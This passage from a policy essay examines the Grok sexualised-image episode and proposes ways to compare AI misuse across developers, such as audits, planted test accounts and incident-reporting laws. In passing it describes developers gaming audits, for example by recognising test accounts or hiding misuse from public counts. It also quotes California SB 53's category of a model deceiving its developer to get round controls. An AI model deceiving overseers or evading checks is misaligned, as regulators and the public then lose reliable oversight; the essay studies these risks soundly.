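Researchers could count Grok's images without X's help, but they took a risk in doing so. X refused the Delft researchers' request for data under the EU's Digital Services Act, so they used ten accounts created for the purpose, which they acknowledge probably broke X's rules. Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that X also blocked research by AlgorithmWatch, a German nonprofit. Musk had sued CCDH in 2023 over an earlier study of hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was still pending in January 2026.

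### Which came first

xAI had added image editing to Grok in December 2025. Demand took off on 31 December, when Musk, who owns both X and xAI, posted a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. The table shows what followed.

| Date in January 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 | Ofcom, the UK regulator, contacts X and demands an explanation by 9 January |
| 7 | Bloomberg reports that Grok is making thousands of undressed images an hour |
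| 8 | X limits image-making through Grok's account to paying users |
| 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| 14 | X announces a block on images of real people in revealing clothing |
| 22 | The New York Times and CCDH publish their estimates |
| 26 | The European Commission opens an investigation |

The estimates of 1.8 and 3 million can't have caused either restriction, because they came out more than a week after the second one. Bloomberg's hourly figure came out a day before the first restriction, so that outside count may have played some part.

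Press coverage and victims' complaints started earlier and continued throughout. Official pressure also came before both restrictions. Ofcom (2026) reports that it contacted X three days before the first restriction and opened its formal investigation two days before the second. Fontana and colleagues date the first restriction to 9 January, the day of Ofcom's deadline. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue and, in the worst cases, ask a court to block a site. Authorities in India, Malaysia and the United States had also begun investigations before X tightened its rules. The European Commission's investigation, announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), came too late to explain either change.

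Apple also put pressure on xAI, but this stayed secret until April. MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026) describes a letter in which Apple told US senators about a private warning it gave xAI in January, threatening to remove the Grok app from its App Store unless xAI stopped the images. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* adds that Apple rejected xAI's first update as inadequate and approved a later one.

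### What moved the company

Customers leaving for a rival did not have that effect. On 6 January, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images. The scandal may even have brought in users.

Apple's threat has the most direct link to a change in the product, because xAI had to submit a second update to satisfy Apple. The threat was much like Spamhaus's blacklist in that both let another organisation cut a company off from people it needed to reach.

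Publicity probably helped prompt Apple to act. Vikhyat writes in *Apple told Grok to fix deepfake issues or risk App Store removal* that Apple found both the Grok and X apps in breach of its rules after a surge of complaints. Three senators had also publicly urged Apple and Google to remove both apps, arguing in a letter published by Senator Wyden's office that inaction would make "a mockery" of the app stores' moderation. A count or a news story can therefore affect a developer that doesn't mind the embarrassment, if a company it depends on does.

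Still, Apple's threat concerned the Grok app, and the January restrictions applied to Grok's public account on X. Conger and colleagues found on 22 January that users could still make sexual content privately through the app and website. xAI may have dealt first with the images that the public could see and count. If so, a ranking would carry a similar risk, because a developer could improve its score by moving misuse out of sight. But the law may explain the difference equally well. MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law* reports that Ofcom's investigation doesn't cover xAI, because the Online Safety Act is limited in scope. X therefore faced more scrutiny than xAI from both the public and the British regulator.

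All this pressure arrived within about two weeks, and there was no comparable company that escaped it. None of the counts ranked Grok against other image generators. The episode supports the view that AI developers react to very public misuse, but it provides little evidence about whether they would react to a league table. It was also an extreme case, because the images included children, the victims could see what had happened to them, and sharing such images was already illegal in Britain.

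### A partial and narrow fix

The first restriction greatly reduced the number of images, but paying users could still make them. Fontana and colleagues cite an independent audit that accused X of making money from the feature without dealing with the risk. After the second restriction, Grok mostly did not respond to the specific requests X had mentioned, but it still made some similar images.

The problem continued into spring, with confirmed cases throughout the five weeks of the Delft study. They usually made up a few percent of each day's image conversations, and once just over 6 percent. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still on the Grok platform. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites Reuters tests in which Grok sexualised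 pictures of people even when the tester said those people had not consented.

It is also unclear whether xAI invested much in prevention. Vergnolle cites a press report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. An outside estimate put Grok's monthly users at 83.5 million by the end of that year. A much larger team in 2026 would be better evidence of investment than the restrictions, which may have cost little to introduce. X's risk reports did not help outsiders judge this either. Vergnolle found that none of the three it had published under the Digital Services Act mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of CSAM a "low risk item".

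Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that Ofcom found X accounts that could view pornography without an age check. X fixed this immediately after Ofcom raised it. The fault was unrelated to the Grok reports, but X's quick fix resembles xAI's response to private pressure from NCMEC. Ofcom had still not reached a decision on illegal content, including the intimate images, by 14 October, nine months after opening the case.

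Ofcom also runs its own tests. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* describes a plan to test X and Grok in February and March 2026 using accounts and devices run by Ofcom. Such tests don't depend on the company's records, and unlike a newspaper or a nonprofit, Ofcom can follow them up with a fine.

### The EU ban on "nudification" applications

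The EU then made this kind of misuse partly the developer's responsibility. Its ban on AI "nudification" began to apply on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban covers AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio depicting an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. A second clause covers CSAM. *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide turnover.

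The ban also affects general-purpose tools, not only applications built for undressing people. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, explains that providers may not put an AI system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against such material, for example abuse detection. Developers now have a legal reason to pay for these safeguards even if nobody publishes a comparison. But the ban may not cover everything CCDH counted, because a picture of someone in swimwear doesn't necessarily show intimate parts. A count to check compliance would need a narrower definition than CCDH's.

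Vergnolle doubts that the EU needed a new rule as much as it needed to enforce its existing ones, and the Commission's investigation of Grok was still open on 3 December. That day, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular nudification websites. It is too soon to judge a law one day after it takes effect, but the owners of such sites, like bulletproof hosting providers, have little reputation to lose. The Commission is also asking Apple, Google and Meta how they keep nudification applications off their platforms, according to Euronews' *EU ban on sexualised AI deepfakes takes effect* (2026).

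## Whether misuse can be measured fairly across AI developers

Most misuse of AI happens in conversations that only the developer can read, though Grok's public images are an exception. By contrast, the Dutch researchers could often see more infections at an ISP than the ISP itself could.

Developers can read the evidence of misuse, but they may still overlook much of it. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025), which compares tools for spotting harmful prompts, notes that the in-house monitoring systems of developers such as Anthropic had not been publicly evaluated. Outsiders therefore don't know a developer's detection rate, the share of actual misuse that it finds.

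Even a developer that catches every abusive prompt sees only part of an attack. The Paris Peace Forum's *Bridging the Evidence Gap on AI Misuse in Cyberspace* (2026) describes who can observe each part of an AI-assisted cyberattack. The developer sees what the attacker asks for, but rarely whether the attack works. Companies that monitor networks see the attack's traffic, and makers of security software see what the intruder does on the victim's computer, but neither sees the prompts. All of them may have records of the same attack without anyone connecting those records.

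### What counts as misuse

An address that contacted a Conficker sinkhole almost certainly had an infected computer behind it. AI misuse often has no such clear sign. A request to find security holes in a program may come from an attacker or from the program's owner, in the same words. Reviewers have to judge what the user intended, and reviewers at two companies may judge the same request differently.

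People also disagree about which harms to count. In 2024, the first draft of misuse guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, covered weapons, cyberattacks, deception and sexual abuse images, but not bias or discrimination. CDT and Data & Society, two American nonprofits, objected that people can deliberately use a model to discriminate. A developer's place in a ranking could depend on whether discrimination is counted.

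The industry's Frontier Model Forum sees a similar problem in rules for reporting serious incidents to governments. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that if definitions are vague, each company will interpret them in its own way and nobody will be able to compare the reports. The Forum's members would have to file these reports, so they have an interest in narrow definitions, but the point is correct.

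The best solution is probably to count a few narrow types of misuse separately. Fontana and colleagues, for example, counted only explicit requests to sexualise a real person. Narrow counts are easier to defend, but each includes fewer cases, which makes it harder to tell companies apart.

### Which company a case belongs to

The Dutch researchers had to work out by hand which company ran each network. This step is easier on a developer's own website or app, because every account there is with that developer.

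Many people use AI models through another company's product. That company knows its customers, while the developer may see only a stream of requests from one business. The second draft of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) recommends that developers ask the companies distributing their models to monitor for misuse and share what they learn. BSA, a software industry group, had objected that this may not be feasible. If a ranking counts misuse through these companies against the developer, their carelessness lowers the developer's score. If it counts that misuse against the distributing company, a developer can improve its score by selling its riskiest services through somebody else. Reporting direct and indirect use separately would at least make such a shift visible.

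According to the Paris Peace Forum, criminal brokers also open large numbers of accounts with false details and sell anonymous access to them. If a broker serves 20,000 customers through 500 accounts, the developer can ban every account and report only 500 cases. Counting accounts can also overstate the number of misusers, since one scammer could open 500 accounts. Hosting has a similar problem because layers of small companies resell the services of larger ones. Korczyński and Noroozian list this among the unsolved problems in measuring hosting abuse.

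Some crimes involve several models. A scammer might write messages with one, make a fake photograph with another and build a website with a third. The simplest rule for a ranking is to count the crime once for each developer whose model was used, as long as nobody adds up the developers' totals to estimate the number of crimes. But this rule treats a model that corrected the scammer's spelling the same as one that wrote malicious software. The alternative is to judge how much each model contributed, which investigators often can't do. INTERPOL writes in a contribution to the Paris Peace Forum's paper that AI may be only one factor in a broader criminal scheme, which makes it hard to compare trends between countries.

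### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, can see almost nothing of what people do with it. The developer has no accounts to ban, so a table of bans would show none, even if people often misused the model. The Paris Peace Forum reports that malicious activity is moving towards these models, so the gap between recorded bans and actual misuse is likely to grow.

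Outsiders can still learn something from what people post online. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared ten popular families of open-weight video models by searching for each model's name in three ordinary Reddit forums and three devoted to sexual content. It also searched Civitai, a site where people share modified models and the videos they make with them, and an archive of Civitai material.

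For each model, the researchers divided its share of the sexual results by its share of the other results. A ratio above 1 means the model turned up more often in sexual content than expected from its general popularity. The table gives the ratios for five of the models, with a dash where there was no figure.

| Model | Mentions on Reddit | Modified models on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai |
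|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 2.54 | 1.50 | 1.04 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 1.90 | 0.89 | – |
| HunyuanVideo | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.48 |
| LTX-Video | 0.04 | 2.33 | 0.17 |
| Mochi 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | – |

This is the closest AI counterpart to the Dutch method, because it needs no data from the developers and adjusts for popularity. The adjustment makes a large difference. People had used Wan for 94 percent of the sexual videos on Civitai, but they had also used it for 91 percent of the other videos, so the high share mostly reflects Wan's popularity.

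However, the order of the models depends heavily on the data source. LTX-Video has the lowest of the five ratios on Reddit and the highest among modified models. Sexual content is also not necessarily misuse, since the people shown may be invented or may have consented. Kamachee and colleagues assume that a model's use for sexual content in general is a good guide to its use for images made without consent. The ratios only compare open-weight models with one another, so they can't be used to compare Wan with ChatGPT.

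### Users, conversations or tokens

ISPs have an obvious unit of size, the subscriber. AI developers could divide their abuse counts by users, conversations or tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. As with hosting companies, the choice of unit can reverse a ranking.

Suppose company C has 50 million users, who hold 500 million conversations a month, 5,000 of them abusive. Company D sells mainly to programmers who use its model all day. Its 20 million users hold 1 billion conversations a month, 4,000 of them abusive. D has more abusive conversations per million users (200 versus 100) but fewer per million conversations (4 versus 10). Measuring abuse per token would probably make D look better still, because a long programming task uses far more text than a chat.

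A sensible abuse rate uses the same unit in the numerator and denominator, such as banned accounts divided by active accounts, or abusive conversations divided by all conversations. Tokens are a poor unit for most purposes because a threatening message can be very short. Accounts are also imperfect because a person may have several and a business may share one. "Active" needs a strict definition too, or a company could lower its rate by counting accounts that nobody uses.

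Researchers could buy subscriber numbers for ISPs, but AI developers would have to supply most of the equivalent figures themselves. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, comments by Schuett, Williams and colleagues on NIST's first draft, recommends that developers' transparency reports describe the fields in which people use a model, the tasks it performs and trends in usage. Those details would help researchers adjust for differences between developers' customers as well as for developers' size.

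Differences in the mix of accounts could easily dominate a ranking. If 200 in a million free accounts and 20 in a million business accounts belonged to misusers at every company, a company with 90 percent free accounts would have an overall rate of 182 per million, and one with 10 percent free accounts would have 38. The first rate is almost five times the second, even though the companies are equally good at preventing misuse. AI researchers could compare free accounts only with other free accounts, much as the Dutch researchers limited their comparison to consumer broadband.

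Adjusting for everything would be a mistake, though. If a company attracts criminals because it lets anyone sign up with a throwaway email address, it chose that policy, and the ranking should reflect it. Adjusting for the languages its customers speak makes more sense.

### How a table of bans can punish the better company

Even with perfect definitions and the right denominator, comparing bans can rank companies in the wrong order. In the following invented example, developers A and B have the same number of misusers, but A has twice as many users and finds far more of the misuse.

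| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 50 million |
| Misusers | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of misusers found | 80% | 20% |
| Accounts banned | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Bans per million users | 80 | 40 |
| Misusers per million users | 100 | 200 |
| Misusers not found, per million users | 20 | 160 |

A has half B's rate of misuse, and B leaves eight times as many misusers active, relative to its size. But a reader who judges misuse by bans will conclude that A is twice as bad as B.

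Treating a high number of bans as a good sign would also mislead, because a company can ban more accounts just by having more misusers. Suppose a third company is as large as B and equally bad at finding misuse, but has ten times as many misusers. It would ban 20,000 accounts, or 400 per million users, and rank far above A.

The Dutch researchers missed many infections, but they used the same spam trap and the same sinkholes for every ISP. If a sinkhole detects only a tenth of the infections at each ISP, the totals are too low but the ranking is still correct. AI developers also miss misuse, but each uses its own detection system, so a difference in their reported rates could come from detection rather than misuse. A fair comparison needs either an estimate of each developer's detection rate or a measurement that doesn't depend on that rate.

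### Reviewing a random sample

An auditor could estimate prevalence, the true share of accounts involved in misuse, by checking a random sample of accounts. The estimate would not depend on how well the developer detects misuse, as long as the sample included accounts the developer had already banned.

Misuse is rare, however, so the samples have to be very large. If an auditor checked 100,000 random accounts at each company in the example, they would find, on average, 10 cases at A and 20 at B. The 95 percent confidence intervals for those counts would overlap, running from about 5 to 18 cases at A and from about 12 to 31 at B. If the two companies really had the same rate, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in ten. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the twofold difference, the auditor would need roughly 235,000 accounts at each company. Comparing a single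 type of misuse would take even larger samples, because if a tenth of the cases were fraud, the original sample would contain one fraudster at A and two at B.

Leaving out the banned accounts would make these two companies easier to tell apart. A sample of 100,000 open accounts should contain about 2 misusers at A (interval about 0 to 7) and 16 at B (about 9 to 26). This version measures the misuse that gets past the developer, which is arguably what the public most wants to know about.

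Checking 100,000 accounts at five minutes each would take over 8,000 hours. NIST suggests that developers scan for misuse with automated tools first and have people check the results, and an auditor could do the same. But the auditor would still need to sample the accounts that the software had cleared, because software misses some misuse. Finding no misuse in 50,000 of those accounts would still be compatible with as many as 60 misusers per million, more than half of A's true rate.

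Small errors by reviewers can also distort the comparison when misuse is this rare. If reviewers classify one innocent account in 10,000 as a misuser, they add about 100 false cases per million accounts at each company. A would then appear to have 200 misusers per million and B 300, making B's rate look 1.5 times A's instead of twice as high.

A government regulator with the legal power could run such an audit, or an accounting firm could run it under contract. Either audit would intrude on the privacy of many people. Of the 100,000 customers in the sample from A, about 99,990 would have done nothing wrong, and some would have asked the chatbot about their health or their marriage. Auditors could work inside the company with the names removed, but people often identify themselves in what they write. A company could also cheat by closing suspicious accounts just before the audit or by deleting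 old conversations, so the auditor should choose the date and draw the sample itself.

### Timing how fast an account closes

Korczyński and Noroozian distinguish between counting abuse and measuring how quickly a company deals with it. Response time needs no denominator, so using it avoids the argument over whether to divide by users or tokens.

The average time a developer takes to close a misused account depends on when timing starts. Suppose it starts at detection, and B closes each of the 2,000 accounts it finds in one hour but never notices the other 8,000. If A takes a day to close each of the 8,000 it finds, its average is 24 times longer than B's, although it stops four times as many misusers.

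Measuring response time from when an outsider reports an account would treat AI developers alike. Police, security companies or a hotline could supply the reports. The Dutch CSAM monitor also measured from the time of the report, and hotline staff could check whether the material was gone by revisiting the web page. Outsiders can't revisit another person's chatbot account, so an auditor would have to look at the developer's records. This would intrude fairly little on users' privacy, because the auditor would only need to see when the developer received each report and when it closed the account.

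A company could improve its response time by handling reports from well-known senders first, as the raided Dutch host did with Spamhaus. It could also close every reported account immediately without investigating, so the measure would need to include the share of closures that the company later reversed. Even a quick, correct closure may not stop the misuse, because a banned user can open another account the same day. Response times are useful for finding companies that ignore complaints, but of little use for estimating how much misuse those companies have.

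### Sending in test accounts

Testers can measure a developer's detection rate by opening accounts, behaving as misusers do and recording what share of the accounts the developer catches. Dividing the developer's bans by that rate gives an estimate of how many misusers it has. Company A's 8,000 bans, divided by its detection rate of 0.8, give an estimate of 10,000 misusers.

Planting test accounts takes far fewer accounts than a random audit. Suppose testers plant 100 accounts at each company, a thousandth as many as in the audit, and A catches 80 while B catches 20. Allowing for chance in the test, A would have about 92 to 113 misusers per million users and B about 137 to 315, so the ranges don't overlap.

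The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the testers imitate real criminals, who differ widely in skill. A developer may catch clumsy testers much more easily than a professional fraudster. The calculation also assumes that every banned account belonged to a misuser. If a tenth of A's bans were mistakes, its true total would be 9,000.

A public body would be the natural choice to run the tests. Ofcom already planned tests of X and Grok with its own accounts, and the UK's AI Security Institute has published *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, which sets out a step-by-step way to assess a developer's protections. Testers need the developer's permission or a legal right to test, since their accounts will usually break its rules. NIST recommends that developers consider waiving their terms of service and legal liability for people testing their safeguards.

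Planted accounts involve no real customers, so they raise almost no privacy concerns. Testers still have to avoid causing harm or breaking the law, which rules out making CSAM. For dangerous subjects, NIST suggests harmless substitute tasks that are at least as easy as the real ones. Testers can use these to find out whether a safeguard can fail, but a monitoring system may ignore a harmless task that only resembles a dangerous one.

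Developers could cheat by learning to recognise the testers' accounts, for example if they are all new and paid for with similar cards. Testers would have to keep varying their methods and open some accounts long before using them. Even so, test accounts combined with published counts of bans and active users look like the most practical starting point, because most of the information comes from totals that developers could publish without exposing any customer.

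### Evidence from victims and police

Police sometimes find chat logs on a suspect's computer, and security companies study the malicious software and fake websites that attackers leave behind. This evidence comes from outside the developer, as sinkhole data did for ISPs, and it concerns people who were trying to cause harm.

Misuse of AI is hard to count. According to the Paris Peace Forum, there is no agreed standard for labeling a cyberattack as AI-related and no system for tracking such cases across operations. During a break-in, defenders need to stop the attack, not find out whether a model wrote the code. Even when the use of AI is obvious, it is often unclear from the text or program which company's model produced it.

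Counts of publicly reported incidents are skewed toward famous companies, as press coverage is. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) breaks down 319 incidents from 2011 to 2024 by company. Twitter/X accounted for 28 percent of the misuse incidents, Google for 23 percent of the discrimination incidents and Meta for 25 percent of the safety incidents. These shares cover only known incidents, aren't adjusted for the number of users, and don't separate a company's AI developers from its social network.

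Outside evidence would be more useful than planted accounts for checking detection rates, because it would test detection on real criminals. If police recovered 50 account names from seized computers, each developer could report how many of the accounts on its own service it had already banned. The results might overstate detection rates, because criminals careless enough to get caught by the police may also be easier for a developer to spot.

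Police forces, hotlines and security companies could all contribute data. The data would mostly concern suspects, but it could also identify victims or expose an investigation, and INTERPOL asks for protections against this. Simply counting traces would discourage developers from marking their images as AI-made, because a developer that does so is easy to identify and would collect more cases than one that leaves no mark. Criminals could also leave false traces that point to another company.

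### Proposals for a common measure

Nobody seems to have published a detailed proposal for a misuse rate that readers could compare across AI developers. Such a rate would need an agreed definition of misuse, a denominator and an independent check on detection. Existing proposals supply some of these or measure something related.

NIST's draft comes closest on detection. It recommends that developers regularly test their misuse-detection systems, including by having people try to evade them, and document how they judged the results. But each company would choose its own tests, and the draft's monitoring recommendations don't include a common misuse rate.

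Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a standard measure of how much a model adds to a person's ability to cause harm. They complain that AI companies test this with different tasks, criteria and ways of reporting, so readers cannot compare the results. In their design, some participants work alone with ordinary tools such as a search engine, others work with the model, and the model also attempts the tasks by itself. The main result is a ratio:

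U = performance of people with the model ÷ performance of people without it

If people complete 10 percent of a task without the model and 50 percent with it, U is 5. A rise from 1 to 5 percent also gives 5, so readers would need the underlying figures too. If people complete none of the task without the model but some of it with the model, the ratio is infinite, and the researchers treat this as a warning that the model has given people a new ability.

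This measure could help account for severity, which a simple count leaves out. A thousand people asking for bad advice may matter less than one person who gets real help with a weapon. But U measures what a model could do for a misuser, not how many misusers there are. Two developers with identical models would get the same score even if one banned misusers within minutes and the other never looked for them.

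The Paris Peace Forum plans to publish an annual AI-Cyber Threat Index, with the first edition due in November 2026. It would draw on sources including developers' data on trends in malicious prompts, signs of AI use in attacks, prices on criminal markets and records of harm to organisations such as hospitals. The combined data could reveal much that no single company can see. However, the Forum describes the index as an assessment of the overall threat for policymakers, not a comparison of developers. Contributors keep control of their own data, which makes it easier for companies to join but also makes them harder to rank.

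### What AI developers already share

The main channel for sharing information between AI developers is an agreement that the Frontier Model Forum's members signed in March 2025. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may share information about dangerous capabilities, people or groups trying to break into or manipulate models, and weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards).

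In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* judged it unclear how Frontier Model Forum members were using the agreement. The Forum's later update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, gives some examples. Members had shared collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, and the Forum had used shared information to develop guidance and test data on biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve both harmless and dangerous purposes. The update gives no figures for how much members shared or how much misuse this prevented.

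Competitors pool security information through the Forum's system, as they did through AbuseHUB, but for a different purpose. AbuseHUB told each ISP about its own infected customers, while the Forum mostly circulates knowledge that every member can use, since a jailbreak that works on one model may work on another. The Forum can also pass on details of suspected attackers, which is closer to what a clearinghouse does. A full AI equivalent of AbuseHUB would take reports of abusive accounts from police, banks and security companies and send each one to the developer that could close the account.

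A ranking could not simply reuse the Forum's data either, because the agreement's nine permitted uses, such as improving safeguards and detecting threats, do not include comparing members' misuse rates. The Forum also warns that companies will share less if sharing exposes them to reporting duties. They would probably also share less if they knew that disclosing a jailbreak would lower their score. Whoever compiles a ranking would do better to collect the figures separately.

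Competition law is another possible obstacle, and the Forum says it designed its system to comply. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) calls such legal worries about sharing threat data a myth, because US authorities have said for over two decades that legitimate exchanges of this kind don't break the law. But that reassurance depends on the data being technical rather than commercially sensitive, as prices and output are. The number of conversations or tokens a company handles looks rather like output, so developers may have better grounds for withholding these denominators from one another than for withholding jailbreaks. An independent body could collect the figures and publish only the rates.

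Developers share information about misuse more readily when they are the victims. According to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet announced in April 2026 that they would use the Forum to exchange information on Chinese attempts to copy their models. They also planned to report publicly on these attempts. Each loses money if a competitor copies its model, so they had a stronger incentive to cooperate against copying than against fraud that harms other people.

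The US government is building its own channels, but these too serve other purposes. In July 2026 it launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse run by the Treasury. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* explains that the clearinghouse collects security flaws that people find with AI and helps decide which to fix first. The plan does not involve telling developers about abusive customers. The government has also promised a centre for sharing intelligence on AI security threats, but in February an official could not say when it would be finished, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

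## Whether AI developers would respond as the Dutch internet providers did

If researchers could measure misuse fairly at every large AI developer, the developers with the worst results might improve, as the worst Dutch ISPs did after their closed meeting. Or they might change little, like the ten hosting companies on the Dutch police's list.

The difference between ISPs' customers and AI developers' customers could matter a lot. People with infected computers had not picked an ISP for its lax security, and once the ISP got a machine cleaned, that machine stopped attacking other people. A fraudster abuses a chatbot deliberately and can try another after a ban. In this respect AI developers are more like hosting providers, whose worst customers could also move elsewhere.

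### What the earlier cases have in common

In another case, in 2016, the Mirai botnet took over more than a million household devices and used them in an attack that disrupted Netflix, Twitter and CNN. Van Eeten recounts that researchers and the journalist Brian Krebs began naming the manufacturers whose devices had taken part. XiongMai, a Chinese camera maker, promised a recall and said it had switched off the remote-login feature that Mirai exploited. It also threatened to sue its accusers. Van Eeten thinks that naming manufacturers normally achieves little, and that it had more effect here because the attack was so large.

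The table compares six cases on the conditions that seem to matter. A question mark means there is no good evidence either way.

| Case | Few companies that know each other | Method agreed first | Cheap fix | Staff wanted resources | Official pressure | Little profit from abuse | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch ISPs (private) | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Worst ISPs fell below the average infection rate |
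| Ten Dutch hosting companies (private) | No | ? | Partly | ? | Weak | Partly | No visible effect |
| Dutch CSAM hosts (public) | Partly | Partly | Yes | ? | Yes | Partly | Some improved, others did not |
| US spam senders (public) | No | No | Often | ? | No | Yes | Largest spammers cut spam by a third |
| XiongMai (public) | No | No | Yes | ? | No | Yes | Promised a recall, changed settings |
| Amazon's and xAI's reports to NCMEC (both) | Partly | ? | Partly | ? | Yes | Yes | Fuller reports |
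| AI developers, if ranked by misuse | Yes | Not yet | Depends on the misuse | Probably | Growing | Mostly | ? |

Six cases are too few to separate the effects of six conditions, particularly when the conditions tend to occur together and only the American study had a randomised control group. But a success without one of the conditions suggests that it isn't essential. In the American study, the spam senders were mostly strangers to one another, there was no agreed method, and no regulator backed the emails, but the largest senders still improved.

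In each success, the company could afford the fix, and most of the companies didn't depend on the abuse for income. (NForce is a partial exception, since it earned money from the image-sharing sites that it later asked to leave.) Each company also had an audience. The public wasn't watching the Dutch ISPs, but their competitors were in the room and a ministry would see the results. So a small group of peers and an interested official may be enough to replace publicity.

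How easily an AI developer can fix the problem depends on the type of misuse. Checking uploads against known abuse images and refusing to undress real people in photographs are both easy and bother few innocent customers. Stopping people who use a model to find security holes is much harder, because their intent is difficult to judge. I therefore expect a ranking of image abuse to achieve more than a ranking of hacking.

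### Customers, insurers and investors

A business that buys access to a model worries about wrong answers, leaked data and service failures. A misuse rate mostly measures what other customers do to strangers, so the buyer can learn little from it about those risks. The top scorers in the transparency index sell mainly to businesses, so business buyers may well value openness, but that doesn't mean they would choose a supplier because it bans more fraudsters.

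An insurer that covers a developer against lawsuits has a better reason to ask. It could charge a developer with a poor record more, which would give managers a financial reason to reduce misuse. But van Eeten lists insurance pricing among the signals that work when companies bear the cost of their own security failures. If victims rarely sue a developer successfully, its insurer loses little from misuse and has little reason to raise the premium. Investors are in a similar position, because misuse hurts them mainly through fines, lawsuits and lost sales.

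The risk of losing ordinary users may discourage developers from tightening safeguards. A stricter safeguard also blocks some legitimate requests, which can easily cost a developer more than it earns from misusers. For example, if a hypothetical developer had 10 million customers who each paid $20 a month, and 10,000 of them were misusers, the misusers would bring in $200,000 a month. Losing one in a thousand customers would cost the developer the same amount.

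Nobody outside the companies knows how many users leave after a refusal. The developers seem to think it matters, since by 2025 they had made their chatbots refuse fewer questions. A chatbot that refused almost everything would do well in a ranking that counted only misuse. The ranking would therefore also need to show the share of legitimate requests each chatbot refused.

### Peers and safety staff

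The people who work on AI safety and policy form a small community. Three contributors to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on California's AI safety law, have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives incident reports. Six large developers already meet through the Frontier Model Forum. The conditions for peer pressure therefore exist, much as they did among Dutch ISPs.

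Peers can also lower the standard, as some leading developers showed when they made their promises to pause development conditional on what competitors do. Security staff at ISPs broadly wanted the same thing from one another, whereas an AI developer that slows down may lose customers to a rival.

It is harder to judge whether a bad ranking would free up money inside an AI developer. Staff at the Dutch ISPs knew what they wanted but lacked the budget for it. A large AI developer already employs investigators and safety researchers, so a ranking might matter more at a company like xAI, whose safety team was reportedly tiny in 2025. Money also may not be the main obstacle. A ranking may be less help to staff who want to delay a launch or ask every user for identification than to staff who need ten more investigators.

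European rules give these staff another argument. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes how developers of the most capable models can meet their duties under the AI Act. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers must give the people responsible for managing large-scale risks enough money, staff, information and computing power. A safety team with a poor ranking could take the ranking and this rule to its board. However, the code is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies may show compliance in other ways. The code also focuses on large-scale risks, which leaves out much everyday fraud.

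### What developers must report, and who sees it

New laws require AI developers to report some incidents, but none of the main ones would produce a public table of misuse by company. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, covers "critical safety incidents" involving models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), there are four kinds:

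- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely

A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. Ordinary misuse falls far below this threshold. If criminals used a chatbot in 1,000 separate scams and stole $100,000 each time, victims would lose $100 million,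 but the developer would have nothing to report.

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The table's sources are DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor, and the Future of Life Institute's summary of the EU code.

| Rules | Who receives incident reports | Deadline | What becomes available |
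|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Anonymised yearly totals, from January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Anonymised yearly totals, from January 2028 |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act, mostly from January 2027 | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours | Redacted audit report from each company, from 2028 |
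| EU code of practice | AI Office and other authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | No incident figures by company |

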